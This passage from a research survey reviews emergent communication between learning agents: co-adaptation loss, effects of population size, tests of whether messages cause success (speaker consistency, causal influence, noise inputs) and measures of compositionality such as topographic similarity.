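The four-object game shows how the error splits into information loss and co-adaptation loss. Suppose the sender uses symbol 1 for both the cup and the key, and unambiguous symbols for the shoe and the lamp. The error is the average of −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the receiver gives to the right object. When an ideal receiver hears symbol 1, it gives the cup and the key 50% each, so its error is 1 bit. This happens in half of the rounds, so the information loss is 0.5 bits. A receiver that instead gives the cup 90%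 and the key 10% has an average error of 0.87 bits, and the additional 0.37 bits are co-adaptation loss.

Rita et al. found that co-adaptation loss overfits much faster than information loss, meaning the receiver becomes good at the training rounds in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Restraining the receiver led to more compositional languages. Three standard techniques helped: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero; and layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal signals on a steady scale. Iterated learning, in which untrained agents periodically replace old ones, helped the most.

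Other experiments in the survey varied how many agents were replaced. Li and Bowling (2019) reset different shares of a group of receivers and found that the benefit grew with the share and was greatest when all of them were reset at once. New receivers also learned the more compositional languages faster. Yi and others (2019) got even better results by resetting the senders as well. In an experiment with images, however, Perkins found that resets made message distances match object distances more closely, but that accuracy on held-out objects sometimes fell.

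These experiments mostly evaluated the language rather than the success rate, which is hard to compare when receivers are reset. A newly reset receiver scores at chance, so the success rate depends on how long ago the last reset took place, and researchers should report that interval. They should also train the baseline with the same dropout and weight decay as the new architecture. Otherwise, the gain from regularizing the receiver can't be separated from the gain from the architecture.

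### Do larger populations improve the language?

Researchers expected larger populations of agents to develop better languages, as larger human communities tend to. According to Boldt and Mortensen, Chaabouni and colleagues (2022) did not find that larger populations improved communication in experiments where each agent could only send or only receive. When Boldt and Mortensen scored the corpora from these populations on XferBench, the larger populations had no appreciable advantage either.

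Two papers from 2026 seem to reach different results. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) reports a large benefit in a discrimination game where the message is a drawing. The sender sees an image and chooses the end points of a set of straight strokes, which a program draws. The receiver then picks one of ten images. The sender and receiver see different images of the same class, such as two different handwritten sevens.

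Kim trained 16 groups for each population size. Agents communicated only within their group, and training stopped when in-group accuracy reached 95% for handwritten digits (MNIST) or 60% for small photographs (CIFAR-10). Kim then paired seners from one group with receivers from another, which had never seen their drawings. Accuracy between groups rose from 22.9% with one agent per group to 89.8% with 256 for digits, and from 15.7% with one agent to 46.0% with 64 for photographs. Chance is 10%, so the largest groups closed 94% of the gap between chance and in-group accuracy on digits and 72% on photographs. Making the individual networks larger brought no comparable improvement.

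Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on ManyNames, with one-symbol messages. Each agent uses the same weights to send and receive, and learns partly by imitating the senders it hears. Besides success, they measured conventionality, the probability that two agents choose the same symbol for the same scene.

| Experiment | Measure | Smallest population | Largest population |
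|---|---|---|---|
| Toquebiau and colleagues, objects in photographs | Success within the population | 99.0% (10 agents) | 95.9% (1,000 agents) |
| Toquebiau and colleagues, objects in photographs | Two agents choose the same symbol | 91.2% (10 agents) | 92.0% (1,000 agents) |
| Kim, digits | Success with strangers | 22.9% (1 agent) | 89.8% (256 agents) |
| Kim, photographs | Success with strangers | 15.7% (1 agent) | 46.0% (64 agents) |

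Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Chaabouni and colleagues measured accuracy on new images among agents that had trained together. Kim held accuracy within each group fixed and found that outsiders understood larger groups' drawings better, so the experiment can't show whether larger groups also communicate better internally.

Agents that use symbols also can't improve their success with strangers. Suppose two pairs have each learned a perfect code for four objects. Their symbols are arbitrary, so the sender of one pair and the receiver of the other will agree on one object out of four on average, which is chance. The same holds for single symbols in a population of any size, as long as nothing during training favours one symbol over another for a given object. Drawings, however, can resemble what they stand for. Kim compared the agents' drawings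 with reference sketches made only to look like the target image, and found that the drawings moved closer to these references as groups grew. The agents whose drawings were closest to the references also did best with strangers, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 in absolute value. The drawings still looked highly abstract to humans.

Success within a population doesn't show whether its members share a language, either. Toquebiau and colleagues also trained populations in which half of the agents only send and half only receive, as in the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues. With ten agents on ManyNames, these populations succeeded in 97.9% of rounds, but two senders chose the same symbol only 1.6% of the time. Every sender had its own code, and the receivers had learned them all. When agents took both roles, two senders chose the same symbol 94.1% of the time. In this game, letting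 agents switch roles affected whether they shared a code far more than adding agents did.

The training budget can create or hide an effect as well. Toquebiau and colleagues gave each agent an average of 100,000 rounds regardless of population size, which is about 11,000 rounds per pair of agents in a population of ten but only about 100 in a population of 1,000. Success dropped by three points, which is small by comparison, and the researchers attribute the drop to the time it takes knowledge to spread. Kim argues that a fixed number of updates per network undertrains large groups and a fixed number per pair overtrains them, and therefore stopped training at a fixed accuracy. The number of rounds needed to reach that accuracy grew roughly in proportion to group size, although the number of possible pairs grows with its square, so the agents evidently weren't learning a separate code for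 each partner.

Whether larger populations improve the language therefore depends on how improvement is measured. The evidence suggests that they don't increase success within the group. There is good evidence that they lead to drawings strangers can understand, but it comes from one paper and two simple image collections. Kim also found that the gain was much smaller when many senders shared one receiver, or many receivers shared one sender, so the benefit depends on variety on both sides.

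### Methods for agents that act

For tasks in which agents also move or fight, there is no equivalent of the plain EGG system that most papers compare against. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 publications and found no method that is best for every problem. Each type has a cost:

- If every agent sends a message to every other, all of them get the full picture, but ten agents send 90 messages per step and 100 agents send 9,900.
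- Attention lets agents pick out the messages that matter, as in TarMAC, but requires extra computation for every pair of agents.
- Communication along a sparse network of links scales better, but information from distant agents arrives late or not at all.
- Agents that signal only through their actions need no channel, but others may misread them, and they often perform worse.

Wittner compared published findings and did not run the methods on common tasks. He also notes that papers rarely measure communication overhead, running time or memory in a standardized way. He may therefore have found no winner partly because the methods were not tested in the same way. Direct comparisons do support his conclusion, though. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the best method changed with the training algorithm. A newcomer should compare the baseline with two or three other architectures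 of different types on the chosen task, and report message volume alongside reward.

### Missing code, versions and settings

These comparisons require a rival system that can be run. While assembling their collection of corpora, Boldt and Mortensen found that a significant proportion of papers come without code. A written description is seldom enough to rebuild a system, because much of the work lies in the details of its implementation. Some influential early systems, such as Mordatch and Abbeel's from 2018, have no open implementation.

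Many published projects list the Python packages they need but not the versions, so code more than a few years old can be difficult to get working, or may run but behave differently with newer packages. Other projects leave out the settings or commands used to produce the published results. Boldt and Mortensen could often work these out, but the recovered settings are still guesses about what the original researchers did. Many systems also provide no easy way to set the random seed, which makes a particular run hard to repeat.

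Even basic facts such as network size can be hard to find. Bailey and colleagues had to try running the published code to learn how large the networks in the surveyed papers were. Readers may have to do the same to check whether two competing agents had similar numbers of parameters.

Boldt and Mortensen single out the code for Mu and Goodman's concept game as a good example because it lists package versions, explains how to download the data, and includes a script with every command needed to reproduce the experiments. In Boldt and Mortensen's own collection, each run has its own folder, with the messages in one file and the measurements in another. Someone publishing a new comparison can follow both examples and add the information the tables above rely on, which is each run's score, the stopping rule, and the range of settings tried for both the baseline and the new design.

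## Testing whether the messages cause the success

A new design can beat a well-trained baseline without communicating any better. When agents also move, bargain or vote, part of their score depends on how well they act. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the messages cause the success and mean what people take them to mean.

### Signalling, listening and reward

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what its receiver does. An agent that always announces its next move shows positive signalling, even if its partner ignores every announcement. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), success in a signalling game trivially depends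 on a working code, so whether agents use their messages is mainly a question in more complex tasks.

The definitions of signalling and listening are both loose. An agent counts as listening if any message makes it behave differently than it does when its message input is all zeros. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand. Measuring how much agents signal and listen is more useful than testing whether they do so at all.

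Most papers offer a rise in reward as evidence that the messages cause the success. Lowe and colleagues accept that agents are using a channel if they earn more when trained with it than without it. But reward doesn't show which of two methods communicates better, because one may have learned better actions. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the T2MAC method earned 1,623 with the IPPO algorithm and 1,554 with MAPPO, but its gain over silent agents was 187 with IPPO and 564 with MAPPO. The version with the higher reward therefore gained less from its messages.

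An unchanged reward doesn't prove that the agents aren't communicating, because they may be using messages to settle something that silent agents settle by convention.

### The matrix-game experiment

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal without responding to each other's messages. They used matrix communication games, in which two agents exchange messages and then act simultaneously. A table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. In "Battle of the Sexes", for example, the players choose between an opera and a fight. Both get nothing if they choose differently. If they choose the same event, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the event determines who gets more.

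In each round, a randomly chosen agent sends one symbol, the other reads it and replies, and both act. Sending a message carries no reward penalty, and both agents see both reward tables. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with 4, 6 and 10 symbols respectively. Each agent was a small network trained with REINFORCE for 250,000 episodes. Its hidden layers fed three output layers, one for the action, one for the message and one for an estimate of the reward.

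When the reward table never changed, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In Battle of the Sexes they averaged 1.5 points each, the best possible, by settling on one event. The researchers then drew a new random table for every round to make each agent less certain about the other's next move.

To measure signalling, they used speaker consistency, which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the version that Lowe and colleagues used, it is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

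SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then does a. SC is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the action, and log 2, or 0.693, if it always reveals which of two equally common actions will follow. Agents that sent random messages scored 0.001 in the 2 × 2 game, while trained agents scored about 0.2. Plots of the agents' choices also showed one agent clearly announcing its next action.

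They then repeated the training in three modified set-ups. In the first, they replaced each message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. In the second, they left the message layer untrained. In the third, each agent had separate networks for messages and actions.

| Set-up | SC, 2 × 2 | SC, 4 × 4 | SC, 8 × 8 | Reward, 2 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
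| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Scrambled messages couldn't help any agent, yet the agents' messages still matched their actions as closely as before. The rewards differed by less than their margins of error. This match between messages and actions, called speaker consistency, nearly disappeared only when the two networks were separate.

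An agent's messages can correlate with its actions because both come from the same hidden layers. To choose actions well, a network needs internal values that make rounds calling for action 1 easy to separate from rounds calling for action 2. The message layer receives the same values, so even random weights tend to produce different messages for the two groups. Suppose one internal value is +1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2, and the message layer has random weights of 0.5 for symbol A and −0.3 for symbol B. The agent then sends A 69% of the time before action 1 and 31% of the time before action 2. Its speaker consistency is 0.07, although nobody has trained it to signal.

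Accidental signals could still be useful, so Lowe and colleagues checked why the agents ignored them. They trained small networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its message as input. Leaving out the message hardly reduced accuracy, because the reward tables already provided most of the information the message could add.

The same pattern appeared when the agents could remember the previous five rounds and trained with a different algorithm. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is frequent, but agents that share layers between actions and messages are common. Training with scrambled messages takes little effort, guards against this failure, and provides a no-channel baseline with the same network as the communicating agents.

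### Causal influence of communication

Jaques and colleagues also proposed a measure of listening called instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. It pools all rounds, so it can miss listening that depends on the situation. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 always chooses the best response. With random reward tables, the best response to "action 1" is action 1 in half the rounds and action 2 in the other half, so instantaneous coordination is zero even though agent 2 listens perfectly.

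Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), which compares messages within a single round:

1. Generate a round and hold fixed everything the listener sees except the message.
2. Give the listener each possible message m in turn, and record the probability p(a | m) of each action a.
3. Multiply by p(m), the probability that the speaker sends m in this round, to get p(a, m).
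4. Add up p(a, m) over all messages to get p(a), the listener's average behaviour in this round.
5. Put these values into the formula for SC, and average the result over many rounds.

Suppose the speaker sends A and B equally often, and the listener chooses action 1 with probability 90% after A and 20% after B. The mutual information between message and action is then 0.275 nats, about 40% of the maximum for two actions.

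A listener that ignores messages should score 0, because p(a | m) then equals p(a) and every logarithm is zero. But Lowe and colleagues report no-influence values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three game sizes, which are the logarithms of the numbers of messages (4, 6 and 10). Averaging over messages in step 4 instead of summing would produce exactly this offset, though this is only a guess about the cause.

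CIC therefore needs its own reference score. The trained agents averaged 1.408 in the 2 × 2 game, only 0.022 above the no-influence level of 1.386. That difference is about 3% of the possible maximum, although the raw score looks like strong influence. The value was within 2% of the no-influence level in 89% of rounds in the 2 × 2 game and 99.9% of rounds in the 8 × 8 game. Anyone who uses CIC should first run the program on a listener that can't see messages, and report that value next to the result.

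Jaques and colleagues calculate influence differently, as the gap between the listener's action probabilities after the actual message and its average probabilities over the messages it might have received. They rewarded speakers for influence in two games where agents gather apples from a common supply. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so a low episode average can hide a few moments when messages matter a great deal.

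Messages can also take effect several steps later. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this by training a second model to predict the listener's actions from the same history without the messages. The gap between this prediction and the listener's actual behaviour measures the combined influence of all earlier messages.

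They used this gap to train listeners, but they warn that most ways of making actions depend on messages don't help with the task. High influence therefore doesn't necessarily mean good communication, especially if training rewarded influence directly.

Eccles and colleagues also describe a way to identify which agent is at fault when communication fails. In their test game, the speaker and the listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener has to name the sum. During training, the researchers repeatedly calculated what the best possible listener would earn with the current speaker's messages and without any messages. If the difference is large but the real listener's influence score is near zero, the speaker is informative and the listener is ignoring it.

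### Why blanking the messages misleads

Lowe and colleagues advise against what seems to be the quickest test, which is to train agents with a channel, then set all messages to zero and see whether the score drops. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so a blank message can lower the receiver's performance even if the real messages carried no information.

Noise can have a similar effect. In the Collectors task, where two agents gather targets before they expire, Wolff and colleagues replaced one-symbol messages with noise at the steps where the receiver was sensitive to them. Average episode length fell from 231 steps to 47, below the average for agents trained without a channel. The drop therefore shows how much these agents relied on messages, but it overstates how much the channel had helped them.

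Researchers should measure the benefit of a channel against a no-channel baseline trained from scratch. They can test whether the content matters by giving the receiver a real message from another round that had a different target. Such a message looks normal to the receiver but carries the wrong information.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov et al., 2026) applies this test to two language models that exchange lists of numbers. The researchers trained the channel with supervision, so this is not emergent communication, but the test works the same way. Each model held one of two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The right message therefore raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points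 over no message and by 34 points over a wrong one. The larger figure is good evidence that the receiver used the content, but it overstates the benefit of the right message because wrong messages reduced accuracy.

A more demanding version gives the receiver a message with a specific wrong answer and checks whether it chooses that answer. In another task, where one model had to look up a code for the other, the receiver chose the wrong answer it was sent every time.

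Replacing messages can also show that their content matters less than it seems. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested small language models that pass on their internal states. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, messages raised accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems by 15 points. Messages from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from the content. On school arithmetic, having any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2. These effects nearly cancelled, leaving an overall change of −1 point.

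Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On school arithmetic, this worked as well as the sender's message, so the useful content didn't have to come from another agent. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, and some of the estimates are uncertain.

### Agents that communicate about noise

A message can pass all these tests and still not mean what researchers think it means. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt Lazaridou and colleagues' two-photograph game, in which the photographs always showed different concepts. The agents had 100 symbols and received the output of a pretrained vision network. In one version both agents saw the same photographs, and in the other they saw different photographs of the same two concepts. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each version.

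They suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the photographs instead of recognizing concepts. As an extreme test, they replaced the photographs' features with lists of random numbers. These contain no concepts, so the success rate of agents that relied on concepts should have fallen to 50%. The table gives the success rate of the best pair from each version.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
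|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Both pairs did far better than 50% on random numbers, which supports the suspicion. A sender could use one symbol to mean "the target has the higher value in position 17", which works for beavers, bayonets and noise. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the distractor in 1,000 pairs of random inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of them. This suggests that the symbol described how the two inputs compared, not the target itself.

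The agents' internal representations support this reading. The researchers measured how similar each agent's representations were for every pair of photographs. In successful sender-receiver pairs, the two agents' similarity scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each agent's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with those from the vision network's output. The sender represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical, and two avocados as dissimilar.

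Showing the agents different photographs, which should have encouraged concepts, didn't solve the problem. It also made training much less reliable, with only 19 of the 100 pairs reaching 80% success, compared with 96 in the easier version.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) makes the same point about games with 128 candidates, where agents can succeed by turning low-level image details into something like a hash code. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried to prevent this by changing the training images. Before each round, they randomly cropped the target, altered its colours and blurred it, separately for each agent, so that fine details no longer matched between the two versions. The agents trained their own vision networks on 1.3 million photographs, and each message was one of 2,048 symbols.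 The receiver chose among 128 candidates, so chance accuracy was 0.8%. The ceiling formula given earlier puts the maximum accuracy with 2,048 messages at about 97%.

| Training images | Vision networks | Accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy on noise | Link between symbols and object categories (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | None detectable |
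| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Altering the images reduced accuracy on noise to chance. It also lowered accuracy on real photographs by about ten points, so ranking the codes by accuracy would put the least meaningful one first.

Dessì and colleagues point out that agents' failure on noise doesn't prove that their code is meaningful, so they also compared the symbols with the photographs' category labels. Some of the symbols matched recognizable themes that have no single English word, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. Success on noise doesn't prove that a code is meaningless either. The agents in the first row of the table did far better than chance on noise, yet their symbols were still clearly linked to categories.

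### Partners who succeed without sharing meanings

Two agents can also understand a signal differently without ever finding out. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but the agents don't know which. The sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the light, so they share only the signal and the reward.

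In 1,000 runs with two agents, the pairs reached the maximum reward. The researchers also checked whether the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal, and it did so in only 49% of rounds. The two always agreed in about 40% of runs and never agreed in another 40%.

Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent X sends signal 1 for red, and agent Y has learned to open the switch in response. When Y is the sender, it sends signal 1 for green, and X has learned to close the switch in response. Every round succeeds, but X would respond wrongly to its own signal.

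With only two agents, X and Y, X can send signals one way and read them another. Adding a third agent, Z, can rule this out. If all three play with each other and always succeed, Y and Z must both read X's signals correctly, so they read signals the same way. Likewise, X and Z must both read Y's signals correctly. All three therefore read signals the same way, and each would also understand its own.

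The experiments match this argument. When three agents trained together from the start, the receiver did what the sender would have done in 98% of rounds, and a fourth agent could join without lasting damage. When a third agent joined a trained pair, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, on a scale from −1 to 1. When two of the three agents never played each other, the group had the same trouble as a pair.

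These agents kept separate records for sending and receiving. Networks that share weights between the two roles might avoid the problem, but a high score with one familiar partner wouldn't prove that they do.

### Which test detects which failure

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Train from scratch with and without the channel | The channel doesn't improve the score |
| Train with scrambled messages and compare speaker consistency | Messages match actions only because the two share hidden layers |
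| Measure causal influence against a listener that can't see messages | The receiver ignores the messages |
| Measure influence step by step | A low average hides the few moments when messages matter |
| Give the receiver a message from another round | The gain comes from having any message, not from its content |
| Compare the best possible listener with the real one | The sender is informative but the receiver doesn't use what it sends |
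| Replace images with noise | The code relies on low-level details |
| Swap the target and the distractor | Symbols describe a comparison, not the object |
| Compare symbols with category labels | The code fails on noise but still has no recognizable meaning |
| Let an agent receive its own messages, or add a new partner | The partners succeed but interpret signals differently |

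## Measuring structure and performance on unseen objects

A pair of agents can pass every test in the last section with a code that is only a list of arbitrary labels. Human languages are compositional, so the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Someone who knows the phrases "red circle" and "blue triangle" can understand "blue circle" without having heard it before. But a customer who knows the catalogue numbers of 15 products usually can't work out the number of the sixteenth.

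### Withholding combinations

Researchers test for compositionality by keeping some combinations of attributes out of training, training the agents on the rest, and comparing accuracy on the two sets. For example, four colours and four shapes make 16 objects. Withholding the red circle, the blue square, the green triangle and the yellow star leaves 12 for training, and the agents still see every colour with three shapes and every shape with three colours. This coverage matters because a sender that has never seen anything yellow can't have a symbol for it, so its failure on yellow objects would not be evidence about structure.

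If the code has no structure, the message for a new object gives the receiver no information, so the reference score is chance. In a reconstruction game with these objects, chance is 6% for whole objects and 25% per attribute. In a discrimination game, the usual chance level applies only if the distractors also come from the withheld set. Otherwise, a receiver could do well by matching an unfamiliar message to the only unfamiliar object.

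Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, ran this test on reconstruction games with two to four attributes and between 4 and 100 values per attribute, withholding 10% of the combinations each time. With two attributes of ten values each, agents got none of the withheld objects right, compared with 1% expected from guessing. In large worlds, agents got nearly all of the withheld objects right. Codes generalized only in worlds with at least 625 objects, so a failure in a small world is weak evidence that an architecture can't generalize.

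The share of combinations that the agents see also matters. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, which had two attributes and 100, 140 or 200 values, and trained on 90% of them. Each value appeared with about 90 different partners in the first world but only about 45 in the last. Accuracy on new combinations was 92.7%, 66.7% and 22.8% respectively, although the number of training examples was the same. Two held-out scores are comparable only if both the size of the world and the share used for training are similar.

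A random 10% of the objects is also a mild test, because the agents already know every value in it well. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, used a harder one. In a world with two attributes of 100 values each, they included one value, 0, in only three training examples, then tested the agents on the other 196 objects that contain it. *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (2023) uses four test sets, which range from new problems with familiar combinations of rules to problems with entirely new rules.

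### Topographic similarity by hand

Held-out accuracy shows whether a code extends to new objects but not how it is built. The usual measure of structure is topographic similarity, often shortened to topsim. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed it in 2006 for simulations of language evolution, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to neural networks. It tests whether similar objects get similar messages:

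1. For every pair of objects, count the attributes that differ.
2. For the same pair, count the edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of a symbol) that turn one message into the other.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which is the ordinary correlation between their ranks.

The smallest useful example has two attributes with two values each, so the objects are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Code A maps these, in order, to the messages 11, 12, 21 and 22, while Code B maps them to 11, 22, 12 and 21.

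| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edits in code A | Edits in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Code A's edits match the attribute differences in every row, so its topographic similarity is 1. For code B, each column contains only two different numbers, so the ranks give the same correlation as the numbers themselves. Each column averages 4/3, so every entry is either 1/3 below the average or 2/3 above it. The products of the two deviations in each row add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3. The topographic similarity is therefore −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5.

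Both codes give each object its own message, so both allow perfect task success, but they differ on new objects. Suppose the agents train only on 00, 01 and 10. Under code A, a receiver that reads symbols one at a time has learned that a 2 in either position means 1 for the corresponding attribute, so it can correctly decode 22 as the new object, 11. Under code B, the message for the new object is 21. The receiver has seen a final 1 only in the message for 00, so it will probably guess wrongly that the first attribute is 0.

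Code B follows a short rule even though its topographic similarity is negative. Its first symbol gives the second attribute, and its second symbol indicates whether the two attributes are the same.

This example is also too small to prove much, because a random code gets a perfect score one time in three. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, eight score 1 and sixteen score −0.5, for an average of 0. In larger worlds, random codes cluster near 0. Researchers can check this for their own data by shuffling the messages among the objects many times and recalculating the measure each time.

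The highest realistic score may be below 1. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three miniature languages for objects with two attributes of four values each, using three-symbol messages. In the first, each position describes a single attribute, but one attribute takes up two positions, and the language scores only 0.82. The other two both score 0.75, although one relies mostly on the position of symbols and the other on which symbols occur, regardless of order.

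To tell such codes apart, Chaabouni and colleagues introduced positional disentanglement:

posdis = average over positions of (I₁ − I₂) / H

Here I₁ is the mutual information between the symbol in a position and the attribute it reveals most about, I₂ is the same quantity for the runner-up attribute, and H is the entropy of the symbol, a measure of how much it varies. The value is 1 if every position describes exactly one attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula with the count of each symbol in place of the positions. The three languages score 1, 0.79 and 0.43 on the first measure and 0.42, 0.13 and 1 on the second.

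Topographic similarity also tended to fall as the channel grew, so comparing agents with different vocabularies can be misleading. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) deals with a similar problem by reporting each emergent code's topographic similarity as a fraction of the perfect code's score on the same objects.

### Do structured codes generalize better?

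People understand new sentences by combining familiar parts, so researchers expected agents with more structured codes to do better on new objects. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in 141 settings, with ten runs in most of them, and counted only the runs that reached 99.9% accuracy in training. At least one of their three measures of structure correlated significantly with accuracy on withheld objects in only four settings.

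That count is weaker evidence than it looks because, with ten runs, a correlation has to be about 0.8 to pass the significance threshold, so the test would miss moderate correlations. The closer analysis of one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each, is more convincing. Among codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. Agents can clearly generalize with codes that look unstructured by these measures.

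Structure did help in two ways. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects. For topographic similarity the share was only 11%, though this figure pools all settings, including small worlds where hardly any code generalizes. Structured codes were also easier for new receivers to learn. When a new receiver was trained on a frozen sender's messages, the correlation between topographic similarity and learning speed was 0.87.

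Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote two languages by hand and trained only the receiver. The objects had two attributes, each with 31 possible values. In the compositional language, each symbol gave one attribute. In the entangled language, one symbol gave the difference between the two values and the other gave their sum, both modulo 31. The researchers withheld a fifth of the objects from training.

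When the receiver had to name the original attributes, it got 97% of the withheld cases right with the compositional language and 8–10% with the entangled one. When it had to output the difference and the sum instead, it got 6% right with the compositional language and 97% with the entangled one. In a third task, which required a different calculation, it scored 0 with both languages. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional language has no advantage independent of the task.

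Auersperger and Pecina accept this but reply that the attributes people name, such as water, recur in many situations and matter for many tasks. Their main objection is that a random sample of withheld objects is too easy a test to show the benefits of structure. On their harder test set, the architecture that Chaabouni and colleagues had used got 0% right, compared with 91% on an ordinary held-out set. Their own agents, which use a modified form of attention, got 42% and 98% respectively. Their agents' codes also had higher topographic similarity, at 0.83 against 0.53. No run with low topographic similarity or low positional disentanglement did well on the hard test, but many runs with high values also failed. They therefore call compositionality necessary but not sufficient.

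The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because only one of the two architectures succeeded. That architecture may have caused both the better codes and the better generalization. In a separate experiment, Auersperger and Pecina trained each agent alone on a perfectly regular hand-written language. The standard receiver averaged only 44% on the hard test, so it can fail on new objects even when the code is perfectly regular. Reducing its internal state from 500 to 100 numbers raised the average to 81%.

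### The receiver's overfitting as an explanation

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, offer an explanation for the missing link. They start from the split between information loss and co-adaptation loss, which the four-object example illustrated earlier:

total loss = H(X | M) + average over messages of D(ideal receiver ‖ actual receiver)

H(X | M) is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual receiver's probabilities are from those of an ideal receiver. Calculating the ideal receiver takes too much computation, so the researchers froze both agents, trained a new receiver on the sender's messages until it stopped improving, and used its loss to estimate H(X | M). They then subtracted this estimate from the total to get D.

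The agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each described by six attributes with ten values each. The information loss soon fell to almost zero for both training and new objects, so the sender's messages were unambiguous. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for the training objects but rose for new ones. Because the sender's reward depends on the receiver, a receiver that has memorized the training objects no longer pushes the sender towards a code that others could learn.

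To test this, Rita and colleagues replaced the receiver after every update of the sender and trained the new one from scratch. With fewer than 50 training steps, the receiver learned too little. Between 50 and 250 steps, accuracy was nearly perfect on both familiar and new objects, and beyond 250 steps, accuracy on new objects collapsed. In another version, they stopped training the receiver when its score on a validation set stopped improving. They measured generalization with another new receiver, also stopped early, so that the score reflects the sender's code and not the original receiver's mistakes.

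| Receiver during training | Attributes right on new objects | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously (the usual method) | 58 ± 5% | 0.22 ± 0.02 |
| Continuous, with weight decay | 72 ± 3% | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Continuous, with weight decay and no layer normalization | 87 ± 7% | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| Replaced after every update and stopped early | 95 ± 4% | 0.39 ± 0.04 |

Chance is 10%. The gap between 58% and 95% accuracy per attribute is larger when measured on whole objects. If errors are independent, a receiver that gets each of six attributes right 58% of the time gets only about 4% of whole objects right, compared with about 74% at 95%. Layer normalization, listed earlier as a helpful technique, hurt performance here, and removing it alone raised the score from 58% to 70%.

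Across these methods, structure and generalization rose together. With the usual method, all runs scored within a narrow range on both measures, which may have left too little variation for Chaabouni and colleagues to find a correlation. The experiment does not prove that structure causes generalization, since a restrained receiver could improve both independently.

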